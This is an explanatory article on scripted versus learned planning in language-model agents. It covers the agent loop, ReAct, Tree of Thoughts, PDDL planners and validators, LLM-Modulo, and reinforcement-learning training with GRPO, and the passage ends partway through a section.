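# Learned and hand-scripted planning in language-model agents

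## What it means for a language-model agent to plan

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop, where it acts, receives the result and acts again until it finishes the task or something stops it. Most of its actions are calls to tools, such as a web search, a command on a computer or a booking form. Companies now use agents to write software, do research for reports and operate websites. These jobs take many steps, and the order of the steps matters.

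Planning means working out which actions will reach a goal, and in what order. In scripted planning, a programmer writes the steps, the timing or the search procedure into the scaffold, which is the code and prompts around the model that control when it is called and how its output is used. In learned planning, the steps and timing come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes whatever it did in successful attempts more likely.

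A traveller might ask an agent to book a three-day trip to Lisbon, with flights and two hotel nights, for at most €900. The agent can search for flights and hotels and make bookings.

### The agent loop

Anthropic describes the loop in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same scaffold as its coding product, Claude Code. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with text, tool calls, or both. The scaffold runs any calls, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool calls, and the user gets that reply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

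For the Lisbon trip, the loop might run as follows. The model searches flights and finds a Friday-to-Sunday return for €420. It searches hotels and finds a room at €190 a night, which brings the total to €800. It tries to book the room, but someone else has just taken it, and the next cheapest costs €260 a night, so the weekend would come to €940. The model searches flights and hotels together for midweek dates and finds a €310 fare and a room at €200 a night. It books both for €710 and tells the traveller.

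A turn is one model output together with the environment's response to it. This run has six turns, counting the closing message. (Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, so a single turn of Codex can include hundreds of tool calls.) The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including thoughts, actions and observations. The horizon is the number of turns from the start of the task to its outcome, which is six for this trip and dozens or hundreds for a large change to a software project.

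The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. After the failed booking, the policy might put 60% on trying midweek dates, 30% on looking in a cheaper district and 10% on giving up. Training changes those percentages. An outcome reward scores only the final result, for example 1 if confirmed bookings cover the three days for €900 or less and 0 otherwise. If the model had bought the weekend flight before checking that the room was still free, it could have ended up with a non-refundable fare, no affordable hotel and a score of 0, even though both of its searches were sensible.

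### The setting as a decision process

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, write this setting as a partially observable Markov decision process. That is the standard mathematical model for making a series of choices without seeing the whole situation. It has six parts, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma, \mathcal{O} \rangle$:

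- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. The state $s_t$ at turn $t$ holds every fact that bears on the task, including fares and vacant rooms that the agent has not looked up.
- $\mathcal{O}$ governs what the agent sees. It gets an observation $o_t = \mathcal{O}(s_t)$, such as one page of hotel results, and never the state itself.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. Some are plain text, which leaves the world as it was; others are structured calls that fetch information or change something, such as a booking.
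- $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each next state, $s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The element of chance matters because a room can sell between two turns whatever the agent does.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward. It pays out when the agent completes the task, and it may also pay smaller amounts for progress at a single step, which makes it a process reward. Otherwise it is zero.
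- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that arrive late.

Training then looks for weights $\theta$ that make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[G(\tau)], \qquad G(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory produced by $\pi_\theta$, the policy that the weights define. $T$ is the horizon, and $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, counting from zero. $G(\tau)$ is the sum of the discounted rewards in one attempt at the task, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attempts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.95 on the sixth turn and about 0.14 on the two-hundredth.

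Older training methods for chatbots fit the same template with $T = 1$. They use one prompt, one reply and one score, so the chatbot has nothing to arrange across turns. An agent needs the kind of planning in the Lisbon trip only when $T$ is larger and each action changes what the agent will face next.

An agent that looked only at its latest observation would plan badly, since the hotel page does not show the fare it found a turn earlier. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in another survey, therefore let the policy depend on the history $h_t$, meaning all observations so far plus all earlier thoughts and actions. They also split each step into a thought $z_t$ and an action $a_t$:

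$$\pi_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi_{\text{reason}}(z_t \mid h_t)\cdot \pi_{\text{exec}}(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The model first produces a thought given the history, then an action given the history and that thought. If the thought is "the weekend is now over budget, so try midweek", a midweek search becomes much more probable. Other notations count a thought as a separate step. *ReAcTree* (2025) formalises ReAct, a common prompting pattern that alternates thoughts and tool calls, by treating a thought as an action that returns no new observation. The behaviour is the same, but the step counts differ, which matters when comparing horizons from two papers.

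Deployed agents depart from the formula when a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once. Codex and Claude Code then replace the conversation, or its older part, with something shorter. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. In a long enough trip search, the agent could lose the €900 limit this way.

### Text, actions and internal states

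Researchers use the word "plan" for three different objects, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

The most familiar kind of plan is text that the agent writes before it acts, such as "flights first, then a hotel with what is left, keep €100 for food". A plan can also be the sequence of actions itself. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. Their planning problem consists of states, actions, a rule for what each action does, a starting state and a goal, and a plan is any list of actions $[a_0, \dots, a_m]$ that leads from the start to the goal. They judge a plan only by running it in a simulator, so a list that is very different from the expected answer still counts if it reaches the goal.

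Agents often don't follow the plans they write. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models (models whose weights anyone can download) write a plan and then carry out the task in an ordinary loop that didn't enforce the plan. A rule-based checker then tested whether the plan's steps appeared among the model's actions in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. On household tasks, recorded web tasks and software repairs, 12% to 45% of runs passed, depending on the model and the task set. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, 42% to 68% passed. The models followed longer plans much less often. On the recorded web tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps.

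The checker fails an agent that drops a step for a good reason just as it fails one that loses track of its plan, so these figures measure departures from the written plan, not bad planning. The Lisbon agent would also have failed if it had begun by writing "book the weekend flight". Still, anyone who uses an agent's written plan to predict its behaviour should expect to be wrong fairly often, at least with models of this size.

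The word "plan" can also refer to a state inside the network that anticipates a later output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for calling such a state a plan. It must cause the model to produce a particular later word or concept, and it must shape the text leading up to that word or concept so that it fits. Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model, they found internal features representing accounting that were active before the article appeared. Switching such features off made the model worse at producing "an", and amplifying them fivefold in cases where a model had failed made it better. Neither change had much effect where the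 right article was "a", which the models produce by default.

Earlier researchers used a weaker test for planning, which checked whether a future word could be predicted from the model's internal activity. This test isn't enough because it doesn't show cause and effect. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. One could probably predict many of its future outputs from its activations, but printing even numbers takes no planning.

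Their positive results cover very short distances, such as choosing "an" to fit the noun one word later. Smaller Qwen-3 models mostly failed that test, and on rhyming couplets even the larger ones often represented a rhyme early but seldom used it to shape the line. These experiments leave open whether an agent carries anything comparable from turn to turn, for example when a hotel booking is five turns away.

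### Outside logic and the model's own policy

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, reduce the difference between scripted and learned agents to two formulas. In what they call a pipeline-based agent, the action is

$$a = f(\pi_\theta)$$

where $f$ is logic that somebody wrote by hand. Note that $f$ takes the whole policy as its input. It can call the model once or fifty times, show it different prompts, compare the answers and throw most of them away. For the Lisbon trip, $f$ might be a short program that runs the flight search itself, asks the model to pick one of the results, subtracts the price from €900, runs a hotel search with the remainder as a ceiling, and moves on to the next flight if no hotel qualifies. The model makes choices along the way, but it could not decide to look at hotels first.

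In a model-native agent, the agent's policy is the model's policy:

$$\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$$

The model gets the traveller's request and the tools, and its weights determine whether it starts with flights, starts with hotels, or asks the traveller about dates.

Sang and colleagues count prompts as part of $f$. If a model reasons step by step because its prompt contains worked examples of such reasoning, they class the agent as pipeline-based, since the prompt makes that pattern of text more likely without changing any weights. They class an agent as model-native if its model learned to reason this way through training, either by imitating examples or by reinforcement learning. The two kinds of agent may write identical plans, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone where a plan came from.

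No deployed agent fits the model-native formula literally, because a model cannot run its own tool calls. A scaffold has to run them, and it usually does more. In Claude Code, a developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, and can add hooks, small programs that inspect a tool call and may block it. If the Lisbon agent had a cap of two turns, it would stop after finding a flight and a hotel, with nothing booked, however well it had been trained to plan. The formula better describes what chooses the next action than what controls everything that happens to that action. Sang and colleagues expect the scaffold to stay, but predict that it will do less to make up for what models cannot do and more to supply services such as tool connections, identity checks and records of the agent's actions.

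### Four questions about any agent

Most real systems fall between the two formulas, and a single label rarely fits a whole system. The same agent can have some planning decisions scripted and others learned, so it is more informative to consider each decision separately: whether to make a plan, what the plan contains, when it changes, and how the work is divided.

Claude Code alone shows several ways of deciding whether to plan. A user can switch on plan mode, in which, as Anthropic describes it, the model reads files and writes a proposal but, in most kinds of session, cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user can also edit the proposal before approving it. In this mode, the user and the scaffold require a plan, and the model writes it. In Codex, the scaffold provides a tool for updating a task plan, and the model chooses when to call it. Claude Code used to provide a similar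 to-do list to all its models. Anthropic now provides it by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models because, it says, newer ones keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Some planning therefore seems to have moved from the scaffold into the weights, but the source is product documentation, which describes the scaffold in detail and does not explain what in training made the difference.

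A plan may list concrete actions, or only subgoals such as "find somewhere to sleep for under €480". It may be a formal description in PDDL, a language for stating goals and actions with their preconditions, from which a separate solver computes the steps. It may also consist of several candidate plans. In one of the set-ups that Oota and colleagues built, the scaffold carries out each candidate separately and a judge picks the best resulting trajectory. Carrying out every candidate is reasonable for code in a sandbox but would be expensive for booking flights.

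When an agent revises its plan depends on how much it assumes. Huang and colleagues compared cautious agents, which planned only as far as the facts they had observed, with bold ones, which guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal and replanned only when an action failed. A bold Lisbon agent would buy the flight on the assumption that it will find a €190 room. Across three models in simulated buildings and households, both kinds solved similar shares of the tasks. When the bold agents searching for a coin in a set of rooms also got accurate statistics about typical layouts, they needed around 40% fewer calls to the model than the cautious ones. Without the statistics, the reduction was modest and the bold agents made far more failed attempts. An agent in a simulator can simply try again after a failure, but a traveller may be left with a flight ticket and no suitable room.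 The prompts told the agents whether to be cautious or bold, so the timing of revisions was scripted, but Huang and colleagues observe that models behave in both ways without such instructions.

One model can do all the work in a single loop, or an orchestrator can split the task among other agents, called subagents. Claude Code supports subagents and passes only their final answers back to the main agent, which saves space in the main agent's context. But splitting a task can make it harder to coordinate. If the Lisbon trip is split between a flight subagent and a hotel subagent, both draw on the same €900, so the orchestrator has to divide the money before it knows any prices or wait for one subagent's answer before it briefs the other.

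## Planning scripted outside the model

Researchers published the best-known planning scripts between 2022 and 2024, when models were much weaker planners than they are now. The scripts differ mainly in how much they leave to the model. The lightest prompt the model to think between actions, while the heaviest use the model only to translate the user's request and have a conventional program work out the plan.

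Most of the experiments below kept a commercial model fixed and changed only the script around it, so they isolate the script's effect fairly well, even though the companies disclose little about how they trained the models. Success rates from before 2025 give some evidence about the designs but very little about what a current model can do.

### ReAct and plan-then-execute

The Lisbon agent alternated between thinking and searching, a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model receives a task and a few worked examples in its prompt, in which a person solved similar tasks and wrote down their thoughts between actions. It then runs in the usual agent loop, writing thoughts as well as actions, until it answers or reaches a step limit. For questions answered using Wikipedia, the examples had a thought before every action, while for household and shopping tasks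 the model chose when to write one.

The thoughts seemed to help. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Google's PaLM model completed 71% of tasks with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt that left the thoughts out. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed ReAct attempts at questions that required combining several Wikipedia pages, and attributed 47% to bad reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% to searches that found nothing useful. Liu and colleagues call ReAct greedy in their survey because the script doesn't make the model compare alternatives before it acts.

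*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that these gains come from mixing thoughts with actions. Its experiments trace them to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task. Even swapping words in the examples for synonyms could hurt performance. If this explanation is right, someone writing a ReAct prompt for an unfamiliar kind of task can't count on the thoughts to make up for poorly matched examples.

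In a plan-then-execute script, the model first writes the whole plan as a list of steps. The scaffold then works through the list, running each step as code or calling the model again to carry it out. The user can read the plan before any step runs. This suits tasks where nothing changes while the agent works, such as writing. In an experiment for *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write four-paragraph passages, with each paragraph ending in a given sentence. GPT-4 also graded the passages for coherence, giving them an average of 6.9 out of 10 when the model had planned first and 6.2 when it had not.

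In a changing environment, the plan may be out of date by the time the agent reaches a step, as when somebody else takes the €190 room. The plan may also have been impossible from the start. Liu, Jiang and colleagues, in *LLM+P* (2023), asked GPT-4 to rearrange five blocks, each of which could hold only one other block. The second step of its plan put block 3 on block 5, and the fourth step also put block 2 on block 5. A script can have the model write a new plan after a failure, or even at every step, but each new plan requires another call to the model.

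### Tree of Thoughts

Tree of Thoughts is a script for comparing several partial plans before committing to one. Its designer has to decide how big a "thought" is, how the model proposes new ones, how it rates them, and which search procedure uses the ratings.

The standard example is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each equation is one thought, and the script runs like this:

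1. The scaffold shows the model the numbers that are left and asks for possible next equations.
2. For each candidate, it asks the model three times whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. The model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. It keeps the five candidates with the best ratings and drops the rest.
4. It repeats the process from each of those five until the solutions are three equations long, then asks the model to write out the best one.

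Let $S'_t$ be all the partial solutions under consideration at step $t$, and $V(s)$ the rating of a partial solution $s$. The scaffold keeps the set

$$S_t = \arg\max_{S \subset S'_t,\ |S| = b}\ \sum_{s \in S} V(s)$$

where $b$ is the number to keep, here five. This is breadth-first search with a cap on its width. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, which follows the most promising word first and backs up when the model judges that some remaining clue is impossible to fill.

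GPT-4 solved 4% of a hard set of Game of 24 puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning in one go, and 74% with the search. Extra attempts alone don't explain the difference, because GPT-4 solved only 49% when the researchers sampled 100 ordinary attempts per puzzle and counted any success. About 60% of the ordinary attempts failed at the first equation, and GPT-4 couldn't go back and correct the mistake.

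The rating is the weak point. In the crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct grids because it didn't recognise a rare word. It mistook "agend" for a typo, though the word is an obsolete form of "agendum". With the rejections switched off, the search came across correct solutions to four of the 20 puzzles, including three that the normal version had failed to solve. But the search without rejections filled in fewer correct words overall.

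Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that the tree is just a way to generate varied prompts. In their view, any guarantee that the answer is correct comes from an outside check, which for this puzzle is simple arithmetic. I think both sides can be right.

A model's ratings can steer a search if they are better than chance, but they must be far more reliable to certify an answer. The *LLM+P* experiments also suggest this, since GPT-4 ranked partial plans sensibly but often failed to recognize whether a plan had reached the goal.

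The search also takes a lot of computation. If the model proposes three candidates at a time, as in the illustration in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and the search rates each candidate three times and keeps the best five at each level, one puzzle takes about 90 calls to the model. An ordinary attempt takes one. The method suits only tasks like this one, where abandoning a branch does no harm.

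### PDDL and plan validators

A program can check a plan only if the problem is stated precisely. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, splits that statement into two files. The domain file defines which facts can be true and what each action requires and changes. The problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal.

Blocksworld is the traditional practice problem, in which a robot arm moves blocks around a table. One of its actions is picking a block up from the table:

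```
(:action pickup
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (arm-empty))))
```

Here `?x` stands for any block. The arm can pick up a block only if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the arm is empty. Afterwards the arm is holding the block, and those three facts are no longer true.

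Suppose that blocks a and b are on the table, the arm is already holding block c, and the goal is to have a on b:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (holding c) (on-table a) (on-table b) (clear a) (clear b))
(:goal (on a b))
```

A three-step plan solves it:

```
(putdown c)
(pickup a)
(stack a b)
```

A validator such as VAL, a widely used checker for PDDL plans, keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. The list starts with the five facts in the problem file. Putting down c requires `(holding c)`, which is on the list, so the validator removes that fact and adds `(arm-empty)`, among others. The plan can then pick up a and stack it on b. After the last step, `(on a b)` is on the list and the plan passes.

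Suppose a model leaves out block c and outputs only `(pickup a)` and `(stack a b)`. The validator rejects this plan, even though it reads well in English, because the first step needs `(arm-empty)`, which isn't on the list. The validator can also report which condition failed.

A classical planner uses the same two files to search for a plan. If the planner is sound, every plan it returns is valid for those files. If it is complete, it will find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time. Neither property guarantees that the files match the real table. If a fourth block is sitting on b and the problem file omits it, the planner will return the same three steps, the validator will accept them, and the robot will fail at the third.

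### Handing the search to a planner

LLM+P builds on this division of labour. A human expert writes the domain file once. The model then writes a problem file from the user's description of a particular problem, using one example of a description and its matching problem file as a guide. A classical planner searches for a plan, and the model translates the result into ordinary language.

Liu and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4 on seven kinds of robot task, with 20 problems of each. On five of them, including Blocksworld and mixing cocktails, the planner found correct plans for 85% to 100% of the problems. GPT-4 solved 0% to 50% when it was given an example and wrote the plans itself. On the other two kinds, LLM+P solved only 20% of the problems in a structure-building task and none in Floortile, in which robots paint patterns on a floor without stepping on wet tiles.

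Most of the failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the planner had no route to the goal. Without the example file, the success rate was zero on every kind of task. In one such attempt, GPT-4 made up a fact called `empty` and omitted the fact that block 1 was on the table.

Errors like these are easy to notice because the planner returns no plan. A file that is wrong but solvable is more dangerous. For example, if the model swaps two blocks in the goal, the planner will return a valid plan for building the wrong tower.

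### Letting the model guess and a verifier decide

In LLM-Modulo, Kambhampati and colleagues' framework, the model proposes every plan and outside programs accept or reject each one, whereas in LLM+P the model never proposes a plan.

The model writes a complete candidate plan for the problem, and may then have to convert it into the format each checker, or critic, needs. "Hard" critics test correctness, using tools such as VAL for a PDDL plan, a budget check for a holiday or unit tests for code. "Soft" critics assess qualities such as style, and can be language models themselves. A critic's feedback can be a bare rejection, a list of errors or a suggested replacement for part of the plan. A controller combines the feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the loop reaches its limit on rounds.

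The critics are separate programs because models of that period were poor judges of their own work. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. Its results were worse when it criticised and revised its own answers than when its first answer was used. It failed to recognise correct colourings it had produced, kept revising them, and finished with wrong ones.

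Any plan the loop returns has passed the hard critics, so it is as trustworthy as they are. But the critics can only approve plans that the model generates. With feedback from VAL, the success rate on Blocksworld reached 82% within 15 rounds. On a version with misleading names for the actions and objects, it reached only about 10%. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, since the underlying puzzle is the same, but it left the model unable to make plausible guesses.

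Someone might accept that weakness for travel planning, because trip requests mix budgets with loose preferences that are awkward to write in PDDL, and LLM-Modulo needs only a critic for each requirement. On a travel benchmark where GPT-3.5-Turbo had a 0.7% success rate with the best existing prompts, the loop increased that rate about sixfold within ten rounds, which would still leave the agent failing about 96% of the time.

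### Automating the translation

LLM+P needs a person to write the rules for each domain. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues removed this requirement in *An End-to-end Planning Framework with Agentic LLMs and PDDL*, released in December 2025 and later revised with newer models.

Their pipeline first turns a plain-language request into a structured list of the people or robots involved, their goals and their constraints. The model writes both PDDL files from this list. A planner attempts a solution and a validator checks for errors. An orchestrator, which is also a language model, reads the files, the plan and the error logs and chooses a specialist agent to make repairs. The hardcoded agents have fixed jobs, such as correcting syntax or checking the order of events, while a dynamic agent follows instructions that the orchestrator writes for the specific problem. The cycle continues until the orchestrator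 judges the work finished or the budget runs out. A final agent then rewrites the plan in plain language.

In the original experiments, GPT-5-mini did better with the pipeline than alone by an average of 12 percentage points on Google's Natural Plan benchmark, which covers meetings, calendars and trips. On PlanBench, a collection of classical planning problems, the average gain was 15 points. It made no difference on easy and medium Blocksworld problems, which GPT-5-mini handled just as well alone. The revised paper adds harder tests, including Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with and without gluten allergies, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with very long corridors:

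| Task | Model | Success alone | Success with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | GPT-4o | 0% | 43.7% |
| Floortile | GPT-5-mini | 26.0% | 68.7% |
| Floortile | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.5% | 53.8% |
| Childsnack | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Childsnack | GPT-5-mini | 0% | 34.0% |
| Childsnack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | 53.3% |
| Sokoban | GPT-5-mini | about 13% | 34% |
| Sokoban | GPT-5 | 34% | 40% |
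| Sokoban | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 20% |
| Sokoban | Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 68% |

The pipeline helped models that were failing, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash perform much worse on a puzzle the model could usually solve alone. One plausible reason is that translating a problem into PDDL adds a step where errors can occur.

The smaller gains deserve some caution. The original tests used 30 problems per task, and a language model graded the answers against the benchmark's answer key. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same results three times, the success rate on a single task varied by up to 12 points. They also found calendar problems with several valid answers but only one in the key.

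With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the orchestrator called repair agents an average of 3.2 times per problem on Natural Plan and 2.2 times on PlanBench. Without the dynamic agent, the averages rose to 4 and 2.8, while success rates barely changed. These figures exclude the calls for choosing each agent, drafting the files and translating the plan. Planning a meeting between three people probably takes about a dozen calls in total, compared with one when the model plans alone.

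Having the model write the domain file also weakens the guarantee. In LLM+P, the model could get only the facts of a problem wrong. Here it can also get the rules wrong, and the validator will then check the plan against those mistaken rules.

### What scripts cost and what they offer

Sang and colleagues call scripted agents rigid and brittle because a fixed procedure works poorly in situations its designer didn't foresee. A PDDL planner, for example, can use only the actions in its domain file. If a robot's gripper jams and the file has no action for freeing it, the planner can't add one. ReAct is much more flexible here, but it offers no guarantee.

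Scripts also take work to build and run. Sel, Jia and Jin, in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025), object that methods with outside feedback need careful design and repeated prompting. Their prompting method, AoT+, uses no outside help and beat both earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks. That result and GPT-5-mini's performance on Blocksworld make the flat claim that language models can't plan look out of date. They also remove part of the original reason for scripts, which was to make up for models that could hardly plan.

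Defenders of scripted planning can reply that some of these drawbacks are smaller than they look. An expert writes a domain file or a set of critics once and can reuse it for every problem in that domain, and language models can help draft it. Kambhampati and colleagues also point out that when a classical planner can solve a problem, it may need orders of magnitude less computing than a language model.

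The code around the model still matters as models improve. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* (2026) and concluded that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete. They count memory, tools and error recovery as part of the scaffold, so their conclusion supports good engineering in general more than any particular planning script.

A script is best suited to a job where the rules are stable and mistakes are serious, such as moving hazardous materials around a warehouse. A person can read the problem file before the robot moves, and a validator can reject a plan that contains an impossible step. The validator needs only the plan and the two files, so it can check a plan from a model trained to plan as easily as one from a script.

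## Training a planner from outcomes

A developer can improve a model's planning without writing any plans, by using reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program might run unit tests on code or add up the cost of a set of bookings.

Most of the experiments below tested open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on grid puzzles, web searches, maths problems and short programs, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the strongest commercial agents can do.

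### One training cycle

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, set out a typical cycle in pseudocode:

1. Save a copy of the current policy, which will produce the attempts while the weights change.
2. Draw a batch of tasks.
3. Run several attempts at each task. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to its probabilities.
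4. Score each finished attempt, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. Compute each attempt's advantage by comparing its score with those of the other attempts at the same task.
6. Update the weights and start again with the new policy.

In the main experiments of *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a batch had eight tasks with 16 attempts at each, and training lasted 100 to 200 cycles.

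The update in step 6 applies only to tokens that the model wrote. A trajectory also contains fares, error messages and web pages returned by tools. If training treated those as the model's own output, a successful Lisbon trip would also train the model to generate lists of fares. Zhu and colleagues therefore leave these observation tokens out of the calculation, which is also what the mathematics implies.

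### The policy gradient

With an outcome reward and no discounting, the return of a trajectory $\tau$ is just its final score, $R(\tau)$, and the quantity to maximise, $J(\theta)$, is the average score. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the model's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

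Here $p(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state, and $a_t$ is everything the model writes at turn $t$, including its thoughts. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain $\theta$, so they vanish when one asks how the sum changes with the weights. What remains is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right]$$

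The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction to move the weights to increase a quantity fastest. For each turn, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction that makes the model more likely to write $a_t$ after the history $h_t$. The formula adds these directions over the trajectory, multiplies the total by the score, and averages over attempts.

With scores of 1 and 0, failed attempts contribute nothing to this formula. Subtracting a baseline from $R(\tau)$ lets them contribute, and the resulting difference is called the advantage. If the baseline is the model's average score on that task, a success makes the tokens in that attempt more likely and a failure makes them less likely. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on what happened in the attempt, the gradient stays the same on average and becomes less noisy.

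PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network called a critic to predict the baseline. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the critic and uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. For $N$ attempts with scores $R_1, \dots, R_N$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}$$

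and the quantity that training maximises is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{j=1}^{L_i} \min\Big(\rho_{i,j}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,j},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

- $L_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt $i$, and $j$ counts through them.
- $\rho_{i,j}$ is the probability that the policy now gives to token $j$, divided by the probability that the saved copy gave it. It starts at 1.
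- $\operatorname{clip}$ keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a successful attempt that had a probability of 30% stops earning anything extra once it passes 36%. This prevents a single batch from changing the policy too much.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Zhu and colleagues used 0.001, and some versions, including the one in *RAGEN*, leave the term out.

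### Two successes in eight attempts

Suppose the model attempts the Lisbon task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} \approx 0.433$$

Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Successes count for more when they are rarer. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would be +2.65, and each of the seven failures would have −0.38.

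Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update can make a pointless search for car hire more likely because the attempt succeeded, or a sensible hotel search less likely because the attempt failed. These errors should partly cancel out over many attempts. Step-level advantages are meant to reduce the problem directly by giving different turns of an attempt different scores.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing about the task from eight full attempts. Eight successes also produce zero advantages, but in that case the model has less left to learn.

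*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of $N$ attempts contains both a success and a failure as $1 - q^N - (1-q)^N$, where $q$ is the model's success rate on the task. For eight attempts, this is about 90% when $q$ is 25%, 8% when $q$ is 1%, and 0.8% when $q$ is 0.1%. A model that almost never finishes a long task will therefore waste nearly all of its practice on that task.

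### Starting with examples

A common remedy is to begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate successful trajectories from people or stronger models. At this stage, the model only needs to become good enough to succeed occasionally. Another remedy is to give partial credit, so that failed attempts can receive different rewards.

The examples may also need to show the skill that reinforcement learning is meant to extend. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of small calculations, in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning led to large improvements on chains of three to five parts when the supervised stage had included two-part chains, but to no improvement when it had included no chains, even though the model could do the individual calculations. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes a similar pattern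 in pre-training, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. A small amount of long-horizon data at that stage improved long-horizon planning, while practice in separate skills was mostly not enough.

Some experiments skip this stage, but many of those start with a model that its developer has already fine-tuned to follow instructions, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### How plans improve without labels

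An outcome reward can improve planning without scoring the plan itself, if attempts with a good plan succeed more often than those without one.

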